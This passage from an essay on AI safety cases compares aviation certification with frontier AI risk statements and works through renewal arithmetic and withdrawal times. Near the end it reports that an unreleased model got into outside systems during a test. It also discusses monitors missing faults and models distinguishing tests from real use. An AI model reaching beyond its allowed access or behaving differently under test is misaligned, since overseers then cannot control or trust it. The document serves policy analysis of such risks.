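Butler and Finelli showed that testers cannot measure such a low rate before an aircraft enters service. The figure is credible because of how engineers design, build and correct aircraft. Levy and Perl describe a guideline under which engineers rank each aircraft function by how dangerous its failure would be and give it an acceptable failure probability. A software standard, DO-178C, then sets the work required for each rank, with 71 objectives for the most critical software. European rules also require that no single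 failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe, so critical equipment has backups. When something goes wrong, independent investigators look for the cause, and regulators can order changes to every aircraft of that type.

Levy and Perl report that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under this standard. That record excludes the 737 MAX crashes because the software did what its specification required, and the flaw was in the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones as saying that a proof can show that a program satisfies its specification, but no mathematical argument can show that the specification does something useful.

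The design work also gives engineers the confidence they need to begin with claims about short periods. Bloomfield and Rushby write that if engineers are 95 percent sure at the start that the software has no critical fault, a failure-free period makes it likely that a period ten times as long will also be free of critical failures. But they add that such confidence requires a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, and nobody understands a large language model that well. An AI developer could therefore copy aviation's practice of renewing claims and still lack a good reason for the first one.

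Barrett and colleagues note that the most advanced AI has no equivalent of the aviation standards, so developers must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

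### How developers and governments state risk

Help Net Security reported that in November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. One reader may take "low" to mean one in 1,000, while another may take it to mean one in 20. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Ratings in words also can't be used to calculate the total risk over time, such as over 40 consecutive quarters of low risk.

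OpenAI mostly describes thresholds and safeguards. In August 2026, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that a forthcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out protections for each stage: isolated environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and measures against misuse and misalignment after release. One safeguard has a number attached, but it measures how fast people can react rather than how likely harm is. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

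OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, supplies two other parts of a safety claim, a defined event and a date for review. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines a systemic risk as one in which a single incident could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, and OpenAI will reconsider its report on each model at least every six months. To fit the ten-year claim, the chance of such an event in each half-year would have to be at most about 0.26 percent, and defining the event does not show whether it is.

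Levy and Perl find that neither the EU's AI Act, nor the main American framework, nor China's regulations specify acceptable risk as a number. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the Act, comes closer because companies that sign it agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. However, they may give the estimate in words or as a score, and each company sets its own limit for acceptable risk.

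In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies in the United States had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement carries out the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. The reported commitments concern who does the checking and by when, though auditors could also check a stated risk if a company gave one.

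None of these accounts gives a probability of harm over a stated period. The companies have adopted parts of the fourth view, such as regular reviews and conditions for stopping, but not the probability estimate that each review is supposed to renew.

### What forty renewals add up to

Suppose a company did state a number each quarter. Ten years contain 40 quarters, so to match the ten-year claim the quarterly risk q must satisfy

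(1 − q)⁴⁰ = 0.95,

which makes q about 0.13 percent, or one in 780. The payment agent's 99.9 percent per quarter would be enough, since it comes to 96 percent over ten years. A company that claimed 95 percent safety every quarter would have only about a 13 percent chance of getting through the decade without harm, even if every one of its claims was true.

Shorter claims don't reduce the evidence required either. To show with 95 percent confidence that the quarterly risk is at most 0.13 percent, a tester needs about 2,340 failure-free system-quarters, or 584 system-years, the same amount required for the ten-year claim. If the company calculates a new bound every quarter at that confidence level, it should also expect about two of the 40 bounds to be wrong.

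Renewal does reduce the amount of forecasting. A claim that ends in March depends on how people will use the system until March, not on what attackers and other AI systems will be capable of in ten years. The company can also decline to renew the claim when it no longer has good evidence. But that creates a risk for anyone who needs the system to keep running. A hospital that builds its work around an AI system under quarterly claims has no assurance that the system will be available next year, and switching it off may itself harm patients.

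If the original argument has a flaw, or the model can distinguish the tests from real use, renewing the claim with the same argument and tests repeats the error. Forty renewals are therefore not 40 independent checks. A renewal adds most when it brings new evidence, such as the past quarter's near misses, or new reviewers.

### Whether anyone can withdraw the system in time

A claim's expiry protects people only if someone notices that the system has become dangerous and stops it before it causes harm. Suppose a system has a 2 percent chance of becoming faulty each quarter, a faulty system has a 1 percent chance of causing the harmful event each day, and a sound system never causes it. If the company discovers faults only at its quarterly review, a fault goes unnoticed for about six weeks on average, and the risk is about 0.7 percent a quarter, more than five times the limit. If the company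 always takes a faulty system offline within seven days of the fault, the risk is at most 0.136 percent a quarter, just above the limit, and shortening this to six days brings the risk below it.

The time available is much shorter for a fast system. An agent that takes a million actions a day takes about 400 of them in 35 seconds and seven million in a week. OpenAI's 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, so they don't include the time it takes to notice the problem.

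Noticing is the harder part. Barrett and colleagues say the argument about new kinds of cyberattack is circular. The developer relies on monitoring because nobody can predict such attacks. If the monitoring might miss some of them, the method requires the developer to assess the remaining risk, but nobody can assess the risk of attacks they can't describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, so that even an undetected attack does limited damage.

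People may also hesitate after a clear warning. After the first 737 MAX crash, regulators let the other planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and they grounded the aircraft worldwide only after a second crash. OpenAI acted after a less serious event. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, but only after an unreleased model had got into outside systems during a test.

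When a safety claim has an expiry date, the system stops unless someone makes the case for continuing, so hesitation doesn't keep it running as it would under an open-ended approval. This works only if the company or a regulator will switch off a profitable system when the case for renewal is weak.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it can't withdraw the model, because anyone can keep a copy. They can also remove its safeguards. People will go on using the model even if the developer lets a safety claim about it expire, so a claim about the harm it may do has to cover all later use from the day of release.
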